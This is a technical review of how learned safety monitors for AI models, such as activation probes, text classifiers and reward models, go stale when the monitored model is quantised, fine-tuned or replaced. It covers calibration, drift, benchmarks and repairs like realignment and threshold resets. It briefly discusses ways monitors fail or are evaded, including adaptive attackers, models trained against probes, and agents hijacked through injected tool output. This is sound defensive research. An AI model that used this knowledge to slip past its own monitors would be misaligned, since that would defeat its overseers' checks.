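# Keeping learned safety monitors calibrated as the monitored AI system changes

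## What a learned safety monitor is and how it goes out of date

A learned safety monitor is a classifier that checks an AI model in use (the *monitored model*) and flags requests, outputs or internal states that look dangerous. Developers train it on labelled examples, as they would a spam filter or fraud detector. The monitor gives each case a score. If the score is above some threshold, the system withholds the reply, a person reads the conversation, or a slower classifier that uses more compute checks the case again.

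A monitor is separate software from the model it monitors, and developers often change the model without changing the monitor. They may fine-tune the model (train it further on a narrower set of examples), compress it to reduce the cost of running it, or replace it with a successor. Nothing crashes, and the monitor keeps returning numbers in the usual range, but those numbers may be wrong. A monitor in this condition is *stale*. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested one family of monitors for staleness and concluded that nobody can detect it without measuring the monitor again.

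### What each kind of monitor takes as input

An *activation probe* reads the inside of the monitored model. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, the activations. Probing began as a way to find out what information those numbers hold; *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers later turned the same tool into a safety monitor. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built a typical set. They took activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, where each token has 8,192 numbers. On these they trained small classifiers to pick out "high-stakes" conversations, meaning those that could have serious consequences in the real world. In the simplest design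 the probe averages the activations over all tokens into one vector *a*, multiplies by learned weights *w* and adds a constant *b*:

score = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The design that McKenzie and colleagues preferred weights some tokens more than others. Because the monitored model computes its activations anyway, a probe needs about a millionth of the computation that a language model would need to do the same job.

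The weights *w* define a direction in activation space, and the score depends on how far a conversation's activations lie along it. A new version of the monitored model may produce different activations for the same conversation. A probe trained on the old version and applied unchanged to the new one is called a *frozen probe*.

A language model can also act as the monitor, using only the text of the user's prompt, the monitored model's response, or both. McKenzie and colleagues compared their probes with two kinds of text monitor. For the first, they gave an off-the-shelf model the conversation and two possible continuations, one judging it high-stakes and the other low-stakes, and converted the likelihoods of the two into a probability. For the second, they replaced the model's final layer with a classification layer and trained the whole model on labelled examples. The *Qwen3Guard Technical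 Report* (2025) describes the Qwen team's monitor, which was trained on more than 1.19 million examples and generates one of three labels: safe, controversial or unsafe. "Controversial" covers content whose harm depends on the context or on whose policy applies. A variant labels each token as the monitored model produces it, so the system can cut off a reply midway.

Duan notes that text monitors are easier to transfer from one monitored model to the next because they don't use hidden activations. A probe depends on the internal geometry of one checkpoint (a saved version of the weights).

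A *reward model* takes a prompt and a candidate response and returns a number for how good the response is. Developers usually train it on people's choices between pairs of responses. It can also serve as a monitor, with a low reward marking a bad case. It differs from other monitors because it is used in reinforcement learning, which changes the monitored model so that its responses earn higher rewards. The distinction between reward models and text monitors is loose. The Qwen team, for example, also used Qwen3Guard as a feedback signal in training, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* reports that the resulting model was substantially safer and about as helpful overall.

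### Measuring a monitor's errors

At any given threshold a monitor has a *false positive rate*, the share of harmless cases that it flags, and a *recall*, the share of harmful cases that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both. To compare monitors without picking a threshold, researchers mostly report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Its meaning is simpler than its name. Draw one harmful and one harmless case at random, with scores S⁺ and S⁻. Then

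AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

A monitor can have a good AUROC and still perform poorly. The attention probe, the best-known design in the study by McKenzie and colleagues, averaged an AUROC of 0.916 across six datasets, yet the study's best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false positive rate of 1%. The best language-model monitor caught 55%. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that operators deploy a score and a threshold, not an AUROC. Gao tested probes that predict whether an AI agent will obey malicious instructions planted in the output of one of its tools. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the threshold chosen in advance to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did something unsafe. Two monitors with thresholds meant for 10% false alarms produced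 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao had required at least 40 unsafe cases, two more than the test contained, and so treats it as too small to settle much, but the gap between the intended and actual false alarm rates is hard to dismiss.

Part of that gap between ranking and alarms arises because Gao computed the AUROC over single attempts but the alarm rates over cases of ten attempts each. A false positive rate is hard to interpret unless its unit is stated. For example, a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps will wrongly flag 40% of harmless tasks (1 − 0.95¹⁰) if each task has ten independent steps.

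A monitor is *calibrated* if its scores match actual frequencies, so that about 80% of the cases it scores 0.8 turn out to be harmful. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) notes that a poorly calibrated text monitor can pass harmful content with high confidence and block innocent content. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores and would stay the same if every score were halved. In the comparison in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the text monitors Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers, but their probabilities were less reliable than those of the monitor that the paper introduces. McKenzie and colleagues' probes mostly underestimated the stakes, at least relative to labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

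The term "calibration" also applies to thresholds. An operator who sets a threshold for 1% false positives and gets 3% has a calibration problem even if nobody reads the scores as probabilities. To *recalibrate* means to move the threshold or change the mapping from score to probability, without changing the classifier's weights. To *refit* means to retrain the weights on data from the current model.

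### A worked example

Suppose the raw scores of harmless cases follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and those of harmful cases follow N(3,1). (Raw scores have not yet been converted to the range from 0 to 1.) A threshold of 2.326 gives a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 75%. The AUROC is 0.98.

Suppose an update to the monitored model raises every score by 0.5. The ranking of cases is the same, so the AUROC is still 0.98. But harmless cases now follow N(0.5,1), and 3.4% of them pass the threshold. If the update instead lowers every score by 0.5, recall drops to 57%, again with no change in the AUROC.

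What reviewers experience depends on a further quantity, *precision*, the share of flagged cases that really are harmful. It follows from the recall R, the false positive rate F and the *base rate* π, the share of all cases that are harmful. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the formula:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

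With one harmful case in every 1,000, a million cases come out as follows.

| | False positive rate | Recall | Cases flagged | Harmful cases caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.0% | 75% | 10,700 | 750 | 7.0% |
| Every score up by 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 34,800 | 880 | 2.5% |
| Every score down by 0.5 | 0.24% | 57% | 2,900 | 570 | 19% |

The last row is the worrying one because the number of harmful cases the monitor misses rises from 250 to about 430, and none of those reach the reviewers' queue. To the reviewers, the change looks like an improvement, since their queue shrinks by almost three quarters and the share of harmful cases in it nearly triples.

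The real rate may be lower than one in 1,000. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thinking and 0.01% contained possible signs of psychosis or mania. Test sets have much higher rates. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or misbehaving agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the cases. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% of sessions its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for each true one.

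A uniform shift is easy to repair, because moving the threshold by 0.5 restores the old error rates, provided that someone knows about the shift. An update can also push the two bell curves closer together, which lowers the AUROC, and then no threshold will restore the old error rates. Both Duan and *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) report that fine-tuning damages frozen probes far more than compression alone does. Duan recovered nearly all of the loss by training new probes on the updated activations, which suggests that most of the information was still there, in a direction that the old weights no longer matched.

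### Concept drift

Statisticians call this problem *concept drift*. Let *x* be the monitor's input and *y* the true label, harmful or harmless. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) defines a concept as the joint distribution P(*x*, *y*), so drift occurs between times *t* and *u* whenever Pₜ(*x*, *y*) ≠ Pᵤ(*x*, *y*). Some writers use the term only for changes in P(*y* | *x*). The broad definition is more useful here because a monitor can fail under any of the following changes.

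- The inputs change. P(*x*) moves while P(*y* | *x*), the chance that a given input is harmful, stays put. This is *covariate shift*.
- The base rate changes. P(*y*) moves while harmful cases go on looking like harmful cases and harmless ones like harmless ones, so that P(*x* | *y*) stays put. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) uses the name *prior probability shift*.
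- The meaning of an input changes. P(*y* | *x*) itself moves, and a case that deserved a pass last month deserves a flag today.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning under Concept Drift* that a change in the inputs alone is also called "virtual" drift, because it leaves the correct decision boundary where it was. Such drift can still change the precision of a monitor with a fixed threshold. When Abbasi and colleagues varied only the share of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that resemble attacks, their detector's precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117.

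Nor do the kinds of drift separate cleanly. As Webb and colleagues observe, the base rate cannot change unless P(*x*) or P(*y* | *x*) changes too. The worked example shows how large the effect can be. For a case with score *s*, Bayes' rule gives

log-odds of harm = 3*s* − 4.5 + log(π / (1 − π))

On a test set where half the cases are harmful, a case exactly at the threshold of 2.326 has a 92% chance of being harmful. In traffic where one case in 1,000 is harmful, a case with the same score has a 1.2% chance. The two bell curves, recall and the false positive rate are the same in both settings, but probabilities that were well calibrated on the balanced test set are far too high in use.

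Precision and accuracy change with the base rate even if the classifier is as good as ever, but recall and specificity (one minus the false positive rate) do not. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) therefore track recall and specificity to tell a worse classifier from a change in the base rate. Calculating recall requires harmful cases with known labels, and a short stretch of traffic may contain none, in which case recall is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

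### How a change of model produces drift

A probe goes out of date most directly when an update to the monitored model changes its activations. The same conversation, with the same label, then produces a different vector *x*. This changes P(*x*) and very likely P(*y* | *x*) as well, since a region of the activation space that used to hold harmless conversations may now hold harmful ones. This does not affect a text monitor that reads only users' prompts.

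A change in the monitored system's behaviour still affects a text monitor that reads its responses. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of undesired replies in several kinds of mental-health conversation by 65% to 80%. For any monitor that looks for such replies, this is a large prior probability shift. In the worked example, a 65% cut lowers precision from 7.0% to 2.6%, although the monitor works exactly as before. Raising every score by 0.5 lowered precision to 2.5%, so a team that tracked precision alone could not tell a safer model from a miscalibrated monitor. The number of flags would distinguish them, at about 10,300 per million with the safer model and 34,800 with the miscalibrated monitor.

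Refitting a monitor on the model's raw output after such an update could make the monitor more lenient merely because the mix of examples has changed. The Qwen team found that doubling the share of safe examples in the training data made their monitor pass borderline cases it had previously labelled unsafe. A better-behaved model would shift the mix in the same direction, because it produces fewer bad responses to train on.

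A change in the monitored model's behaviour can also change the correct label for an input. A request for working attack code poses little risk when the model cannot write any, and a serious risk when it can. If the label *y* records whether the exchange could lead to harm, *y* changes when the model gains this ability, even though the text of the request is the same. A new content policy has the same effect.

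Finally, the model's users and their behaviour change. A model that gains a skill attracts people who want that skill, and people who meet a refusal try other wordings. OpenAI warned that its prevalence figures might change materially as its definitions and methods developed and as users' behaviour changed.

### Known dates and changes that respond to the monitor

Two distinctions matter most in deciding what an operator can do about drift. The first is whether anyone knows when the model changed. A developer who fine-tunes a model knows the date and can *revalidate* the monitor, meaning measure its error rates again before relying on it. This takes little work for probes that read prompts. The labels belong to the prompts, so the developer can run the old test set through the new model, extract the new activations and compare the results. Duan did this, and argues that any change to the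 weights should trigger such a check by default. Revalidating monitors that read responses takes more work, because the new model writes new responses and someone has to label them.

When users or criminals change their habits, the operator is not told and has to infer the change from the stream of cases using statistical tests, often without up-to-date labels. In Prati and de Faria's example, a bank may confirm only weeks later that a card payment was fraudulent. The delay between a monitor's decision and the arrival of the true label is called the *verification latency*.

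Changes also differ in whether they respond to the monitor. Compressing a model to save money shifts its activations without regard to any probe's threshold, whereas a spammer rewrites a message until it gets through. If only the harmful scores in the worked example fall, from N(3,1) to N(2,1), because people have learned what to avoid, the false positive rate stays at 1% but recall drops from 75% to 37%. Few operators would notice, because nearly all the flags were already false alarms and their total number falls by less than 4%. The AUROC would show some of the damage, falling to 0.92, but computing it takes labelled examples of the new, disguised cases, which are the ones the monitor misses. Evaluations seldom cover this kind of change. Only one of the eleven that Abbasi and colleagues examined tested attackers who adapt to the detector, and they themselves assume an attacker who does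 not.

The easiest case is a probe on a model that its developer fine-tunes for ordinary reasons, because the developer knows when the model changes and the changes aren't a response to the probe. With a reward model, the developer also knows when the monitored model changes, but the training steers that model towards whatever the reward model overrates. The same problem arises when developers train a model against a probe. Fraud, malware and spam detectors face opponents who adapt without warning. Monitors for misuse of a public AI model face both scheduled model updates and users who adapt.

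## Activation probes after quantisation and fine-tuning

In June 2026 Duan published a benchmark that measures how much accuracy a frozen probe loses when a developer makes routine updates to the model. It covers two open-weight models, Google's Gemma-2-2B-it and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both are small, at about 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, and two models are too few to tell whether larger ones would behave the same way.

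### The set-up

For each model Duan trained linear probes on four tasks:

- *Harmfulness*: whether a prompt is harmful, using labels from the public dataset WildGuardMix.
- *High-stakes*: whether a situation is serious, using artificial prompts built from matched templates on the same topics.
- *Privacy*: whether a text contains personal information.
- *Refusal-compliance*: whether a prompt is really unsafe or only looks it, using XSTest, a dataset with harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process.

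The last name is a little misleading, since the label describes the prompt and has nothing to do with whether the model refused.

Each task had up to 1,000 examples, of which 70% were used for training and the rest for testing. The probes read the activations at the last token of the prompt, at layers 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. For each layer, Duan trained five probes, each on a different random 85% of the training examples, and froze them. Duan then ran the test prompts through each updated version of the model and used the frozen probes to score the new activations.

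One combination of model, task, update, layer and random seed makes a *cell*. Two models, four tasks, twelve updates, six layers and five seeds give 2,880 cells. Three of the updates had no public version for Gemma, which leaves 2,520. Before the full run Duan fixed three definitions:

- A cell is *eligible* if the probe's AUROC before the update is at least 0.75. All 2,520 were.
- A *big drop* is a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more.
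- An *operational failure* is an AUROC below 0.70 after the update, whatever it was before.

There is less evidence than the number of cells suggests. The five probes in a group share most of their training data and all of their test data. The 1,680 cells that involve fine-tuning, two thirds of the total, come from only eight fine-tuning runs, four per model. The study computes its confidence intervals as if every cell were an independent observation, so they are too narrow. The main contrast is large enough to hold with wider intervals, but some of the finer comparisons may not hold.

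### Quantisation

Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory and often makes the model faster. The base models in the benchmark use 16 bits per weight. INT8 replaces each weight with one of 256 whole numbers times a scale factor, and NF4 allows only 16 levels, spaced to suit the bell-shaped distribution that weights tend to have. GPTQ and AWQ also compress only the weights, but take into account how the rounding affects the layer's output. W8A8 rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits.

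Frozen probes performed almost as well as before. Of the 840 cells across these five methods, 16 (1.9%) had a big drop and none had an operational failure. The median loss of AUROC was 0.002 for INT8 and NF4 and about 0.006 for the other three.

Other results are mostly similar. *Silent Alarm* (2026) reports that INT8 changed the AUROC of its own safety measure by less than 0.011 in every model it covers. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* repeats part of the benchmark with probes that separate safe from unsafe XSTest prompts. Quantisation lowered AUROC by less than 0.005 on Qwen2.5-7B. On the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, AUROC fell by 0.023 with INT8 and 0.036 with NF4, mostly because of a single layer. An operator using a probe at that layer would have had a problem, so Duan's advice to spot-check after quantisation seems right even though the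 average loss is tiny.

### Fine-tuning with adapters

A layer of a language model multiplies its input *x* by a large matrix of weights, W₀. Full fine-tuning may change every entry of that matrix. The method that *LoRA* (2021) introduced leaves W₀ alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, beside it:

output = W₀*x* + BA*x*

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, which Duan used, B and A have about 131,000 entries in total, less than 1% as many. Together they form a *LoRA adapter*. The operator can keep the adapter separate or *merge* it by computing W₀ + BA once and storing the sum. *QLoRA* first compresses the base model, here to NF4, and then trains an adapter on top of it.

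Duan trained three LoRA adapters per model: one on general instructions, one on refusals and safety, and one on rewriting text to remove personal information. Duan benchmarked each both as a separate adapter and merged into the model. The twelfth update was a QLoRA adapter trained for safety.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 and NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
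| GPTQ and AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| W8A8 | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Fine-tuning accounts for 752 of the 768 big drops and for every operational failure. With any cut-off for a big drop between 0.03 and 0.07, the rate of big drops stays below 7% for quantisation and above 35% for every kind of fine-tuning.

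Merging an adapter into the base model makes no difference. Only three of the matched pairs had a big drop in one version and not the other, as expected, since the two versions do the same arithmetic in a different order. Keeping the base model unchanged therefore doesn't protect a probe, and an operator who serves many adapters has to revalidate the probe for each one. *S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system for serving thousands of adapters beside one base model, and reports that people have created hundreds of thousands of them.

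Whether QLoRA is worse than LoRA is less clear. Duan calls QLoRA the most damaging condition and suggests that quantisation becomes riskier when combined with adaptation. But the only QLoRA adapter was a safety adapter, while the LoRA row averages three adapters with different purposes. A fair comparison would set QLoRA against the safety LoRA alone. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* makes that kind of comparison, with adapters that all learned refusals, and finds no consistent order. On Qwen2.5-7B, for example, LoRA did more damage than QLoRA after 256 training examples and slightly less after 512.

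### Why a small adapter can do so much damage

Duan suggests that the contrast arises because developers design quantisation to preserve a model's outputs, which tends to preserve its activations too, whereas fine-tuning has no such constraint. Duan offers this as an interpretation, since the benchmark measures where probes fail, not which internal directions move.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured some of that movement. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, with rank-16 LoRA adapters on different datasets, and compared the average activations of harmless prompts before and after. Call the average shift *d* and the angle between this shift and the probe's weights θ. The average score of harmless prompts then changes by

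‖*w*‖ · ‖*d*‖ · cos θ

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. Only the part of the shift that lies along the probe's own direction matters. With thousands of dimensions, most shifts are almost perpendicular to any given direction, and a long shift can be harmless.

After 25 training steps on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, the shift was 28.9 units long and cos θ was −0.0013, for a product of about −0.04. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the length was 51.2 and cos θ was 0.041, for a product of about 2.1. The second shift was still nearly perpendicular to the probe's direction, but it moved the average score about fifty times as far, towards the harmful side. Shire and Kim had set the threshold for a 1% false positive rate. At the layer where each adapter did the most damage, the rate rose to 1.6 times that target with Alpaca and 21 times with PKU-SafeRLHF.

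The subject of the fine-tuning therefore seems to matter more than its size. Damage to the probe was greatest after 25 steps and smaller after 100 and 400, contrary to what Shire and Kim predicted. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the evidence for this ordering is weak, but it is enough to show that a brief fine-tune can't be assumed safe for the probe.

These adapters reduced AUROC much less than those in Duan's benchmark, with a median loss of about 0.009 compared with 0.037. The two studies differ in model, data, task and amount of training, and Shire and Kim say they can't explain the gap. The 43% figure for LoRA is best taken as a result about these particular adapters, not as a rate to expect elsewhere.

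None of Duan's updates used reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on heavily to train models. The limited evidence suggests that it may disturb probes less than supervised fine-tuning does. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) reports that linear probes transfer better between versions of a model after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable answers than after supervised fine-tuning. Shire and Kim also describe a concurrent study that followed frozen probes through the supervised, preference and reinforcement-learning stages of two models and found that most of the decline in probe performance occurred in the supervised stage. Reinforcement learning that includes the probe's score in the reward should be considered separately, because it trains the model against the probe.

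### Which probes go stale

The four tasks fared very differently under the same twelve updates. The changes below are medians, with recall in percentage points.

| Monitor | AUROC before | Change in AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 5% false positives | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 | −13.8 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 | −8.7 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
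| High-stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 | −6.9 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 | −1.7 | 7.9% | 0% |

These figures understate the effect of fine-tuning, because a third of the cells in each row are quantisation cells, which had almost no big drops. Privacy had 360 big drops. Even if all 16 of the quantisation drops were among them, 344 of its 420 fine-tuning cells (82%) still had a big drop. For refusal-compliance, the share is at most 12%.

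Duan suggests two reasons for the fragility of the privacy probes. The first is that personal information is a narrow, surface-level property, which the model may represent along minor directions that fine-tuning easily displaces. The second is that two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the model on this kind of text. The second reason can't be the main one, because in a later part of the study the privacy probes lost between 0.13 and 0.15 of AUROC under each of three updates, including updates aimed at safety. The privacy probes also started with a lower AUROC, 0.848, so a fall of 0.15 was enough to make them operational failures, while a typical harmfulness probe would have had to fall by 0.25.

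The recall columns show that a small drop in AUROC can accompany a large drop in recall. High-stakes probes lost 0.014 of AUROC but nearly 12 points of recall at a 1% false positive rate. These estimates are coarse. A test set of 300 prompts has about 150 harmless ones, so a 1% false positive rate means a single false alarm. XSTest is smaller still, and the 1.7 points of recall that refusal-compliance probes lost at a 5% false positive rate amount to about one prompt.

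The refusal-compliance probe held up well even after fine-tuning on refusals. Duan concludes that retraining a behaviour need not make the corresponding monitor stale, but this may be too optimistic. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* uses the same XSTest task, the same six layers and, for one of its two models, the same Qwen2.5-7B. After refusal training on 256 or 512 examples, ordinary probes lost 4.8 to 8.1 points of AUROC on that model and 8.0 to 9.8 on Qwen2.5-3B. The two studies used different training data, and neither isolates the cause of the difference in results. Operators therefore can't assume that this probe will remain stable.

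### The signal moves but mostly survives

A frozen probe might fail because the updated model no longer represents the property that the probe looks for, or because it represents it differently. To tell these apart, Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells and computed

recovery = (AUROC refitted − AUROC frozen) / (AUROC before − AUROC frozen)

Refitting the probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost performance. If a probe had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85, a refitted one would typically reach 0.948. The updated models therefore still represented the property, but in a different way. Shire and Kim found much the same, with refitting changing AUROC by a median of less than 0.01 even where the old threshold was far off its target.

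Two studies using different methods suggest that further training can change a model's activations without removing the information a monitor needs. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues studied fine-tuned models with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features. They argue that the features remain relevant but the model uses them differently. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes models trained against a frozen probe, where harmful completions moved across the probe's fixed boundary but remained separable from harmless ones.

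The result is not very surprising for Duan's monitors, because their labels describe the prompt, which the model has just read. Any version of the model that still understands text will represent whether the prompt contains personal information, and a new probe can find that representation. The result is weaker evidence about properties of the model's own conduct, such as whether it is deceiving someone, which an update could remove or rearrange. Duan also tested probes that read the model's response, though in only 12 cells. Their AUROC fell by 0.082, compared with 0.030 for probes on the prompt, so the main results may overstate how well monitors that watch outputs would perform after an update.

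A classifier can fail completely while staying confident, so its scores give little warning of failure. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues added small artificial disturbances to a safety classifier's inputs. Its AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance, but its average confidence fell by only 14%, and 72% of its mistakes came with high confidence. Artificial noise is a poor guide to how much accuracy a classifier would lose after a real update, since quantisation also disturbs the activations and the probes in the benchmark performed almost as well after it.

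### Predicting which probes to check first

Revalidating every probe after every update takes time, so an operator with dozens of probes would like to know which to check first. Duan therefore tried to predict the loss in each cell from information available before anyone tests the updated model. The inputs were the type of update, task, model and layer; how well the probe worked on the old model; and geometric measures, such as the distance between the average harmful and the average harmless activation. Duan trained several standard machine-learning models, including random forests, to predict the change in AUROC from these inputs.

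Simple averages also predict these losses well. Once past results show that fine-tuning hurts probes and that privacy probes are fragile, the average past loss for the same update, layer and task can serve as a prediction. Duan built eight lookup tables of these averages and tested how much the learned predictors added. The tests used Spearman's rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, which is 1 if the two orders agree and 0 if they are unrelated. Each test included something missing from the predictor's training data.

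| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best learned predictor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | +0.092 |
| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 | +0.053 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 | +0.136 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | +0.026 |

Duan defined success in advance as a gain of at least 0.05 in two of the four tests. The predictors achieved that gain in three, one of them narrowly. They fell short in the test on an unseen model, which is the closest to the situation of an operator who has just adopted a new model. The study included only two models, so the predictors had no data from which to learn how models differ.

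The largest gain probably overstates the learned predictor's advantage over the lookup table. When the test holds out LoRA, merged LoRA stays in the training data, and the two give almost identical results. A predictor that takes an adapter's purpose as an input can therefore use the merged LoRA results, while a lookup table keyed to the exact update has to use a broader average. An unfamiliar kind of training would be harder to predict.

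Still, the ranking is useful. When there was time to check only 30% of the cells, checking those with the highest predicted risk caught up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the alternatives did. The predictions were off by about 0.025 on average, half the size of a big drop, so a low predicted risk doesn't justify skipping the check. Duan agrees, and describes the predictor as a tool for triage, not certification.

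### Repair without labels

If an update moves the signal to a new direction, *realignment* may let an operator undo the move without labelling any data.

1. Take a set of prompts, with no labels, and run them through the old model. Store the activation *a* of each prompt at the layer that the probe reads.
2. Run the same prompts through the updated model and store the new activations *a′*.
3. Fit a matrix M that turns each new activation into something as close as possible to the old one, by making the sum of ‖M*a′* − *a*‖² over all the prompts small.
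4. From then on, multiply each new activation by M before giving it to the old probe.

The score becomes σ(*w* · M*a′* + *b*). Since *w* · M*a′* equals (Mᵀ*w*) · *a′*, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped, this is the same as giving the probe new weights Mᵀ*w*. Realignment therefore gives the probe a new direction, as refitting does, but it computes that direction from how the prompts' activations changed, without labels for which prompts were harmful. It also requires the old model or activations saved from it.

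Duan tested this on 216 cells, 54 for each task, using separate prompts to fit the map and to test it. In 105 cells the probe was not stale enough to need repair. Realignment repaired all of the other 111: 51 for privacy, 27 for harmfulness, 24 for high-stakes and 9 for refusal-compliance. The standard for repair was lenient, since a probe only had to recover half of its lost AUROC or get back above 0.70. A probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 and returned to 0.71 would have passed. The actual recoveries were far better. At their best, realigned privacy probes reached 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update, and harmfulness probes reached 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951.

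A matrix of this size has millions of entries, so Duan used two kinds of control to test whether almost any map would work. One was a random rotation. The other was a map fitted to shuffled pairs, in which the old activation of one prompt was paired with the new activation of another. Both made the probes perform much worse than no repair, so the benefit comes from matching each prompt's old activation with its own new one.

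Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, independently found the same thing in smaller models. Probes decayed almost to chance within 1,500 steps of further training, and a linear map plus a constant, fitted without labels, restored them in all nine cases. The map's rotation alone recovered about half of the lost performance, and recovering the rest required stretching or skewing the space along a few dozen directions.

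Realignment was the least demanding of the four repairs, followed by recalibrating the scores, fitting a small classifier on a few labels, and full retraining. Because realignment always sufficed, the study doesn't show when an operator would need the others. Duan judged every repair by AUROC, which doesn't change when recalibration keeps the scores in the same order. Such recalibration therefore couldn't have counted as the repair a cell needed, however badly the threshold was off.

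### Thresholds after a successful repair

Shire and Kim applied Duan's criteria to 18 cells, mostly pairs of successive public releases, and found no stale probes by those criteria. They also froze a threshold meant to give 1% false positives, and the actual rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cells. The worst case was the step from the raw Mistral-7B to its instruction-tuned version, where the rate rose from 1.0% to 15.1% while AUROC fell by only 0.006. In one cell, the update of the instruction-tuned Mistral from version 0.1 to 0.2, the rate fell to less than a tenth of its former value. Recall there fell from 74% to 37%, while AUROC only went from 0.978 to 0.973. Duan's figures for recall at 1% and 5% would not show this, because they don't keep the old threshold.

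Realignment did not reliably correct the false positive rate. Duan doesn't specify how to fit the map, so Shire and Kim tried two standard methods: ridge regression, which penalises large entries in M, and an orthogonal Procrustes fit, which allows only rotations and reflections. They tested both on the same 18 cells and on nine LoRA adapters of their own. AUROC stayed high with both methods, but the false positive rate was still more than 1.5 times too high or too low in all 27 cases with the ridge map and in 13 with the Procrustes map.

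A simpler repair was better at restoring the false positive rate. In the nine cells where they tried it, Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and moved the threshold so that 1% of them exceeded it. The average false positive rate on other harmless prompts returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target, with no new labels and no change to the probe. Recall didn't always recover. For the instruction-tuned Mistral, it fell from 71% before the update to 63% after the reset on one dataset, and from 40% to 35% on another.

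## Reusing a probe on a successor or a different model

Although a small adapter can make a frozen probe stale, Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that replacing the whole model did almost no damage. Tsatsos trained probes on four *base models*, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, and applied each probe unchanged to two successors of the model it was trained on.

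### Four base models and eight successors

Three of the base models belong to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and the fourth is Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Alibaba and Meta turned their base models into chat models by *instruction tuning*. DeepSeek turned the same base models into reasoning models by fine-tuning each on about 800,000 examples curated with its own stronger model, R1. Training on a stronger model's output is usually called *distillation*.

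Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, where harmless and harmful prompts share alarming words. Each probe averages one layer's activations over the last eight tokens of the prompt. XSTest consists of groups of similar prompts. Tsatsos tested each probe only on groups absent from its training data, so a probe couldn't do well just by learning one group's phrasing.

| Base model | Successor | AUROC on the base model | Same probe on the successor | Successor's own probe | Rotation |
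|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
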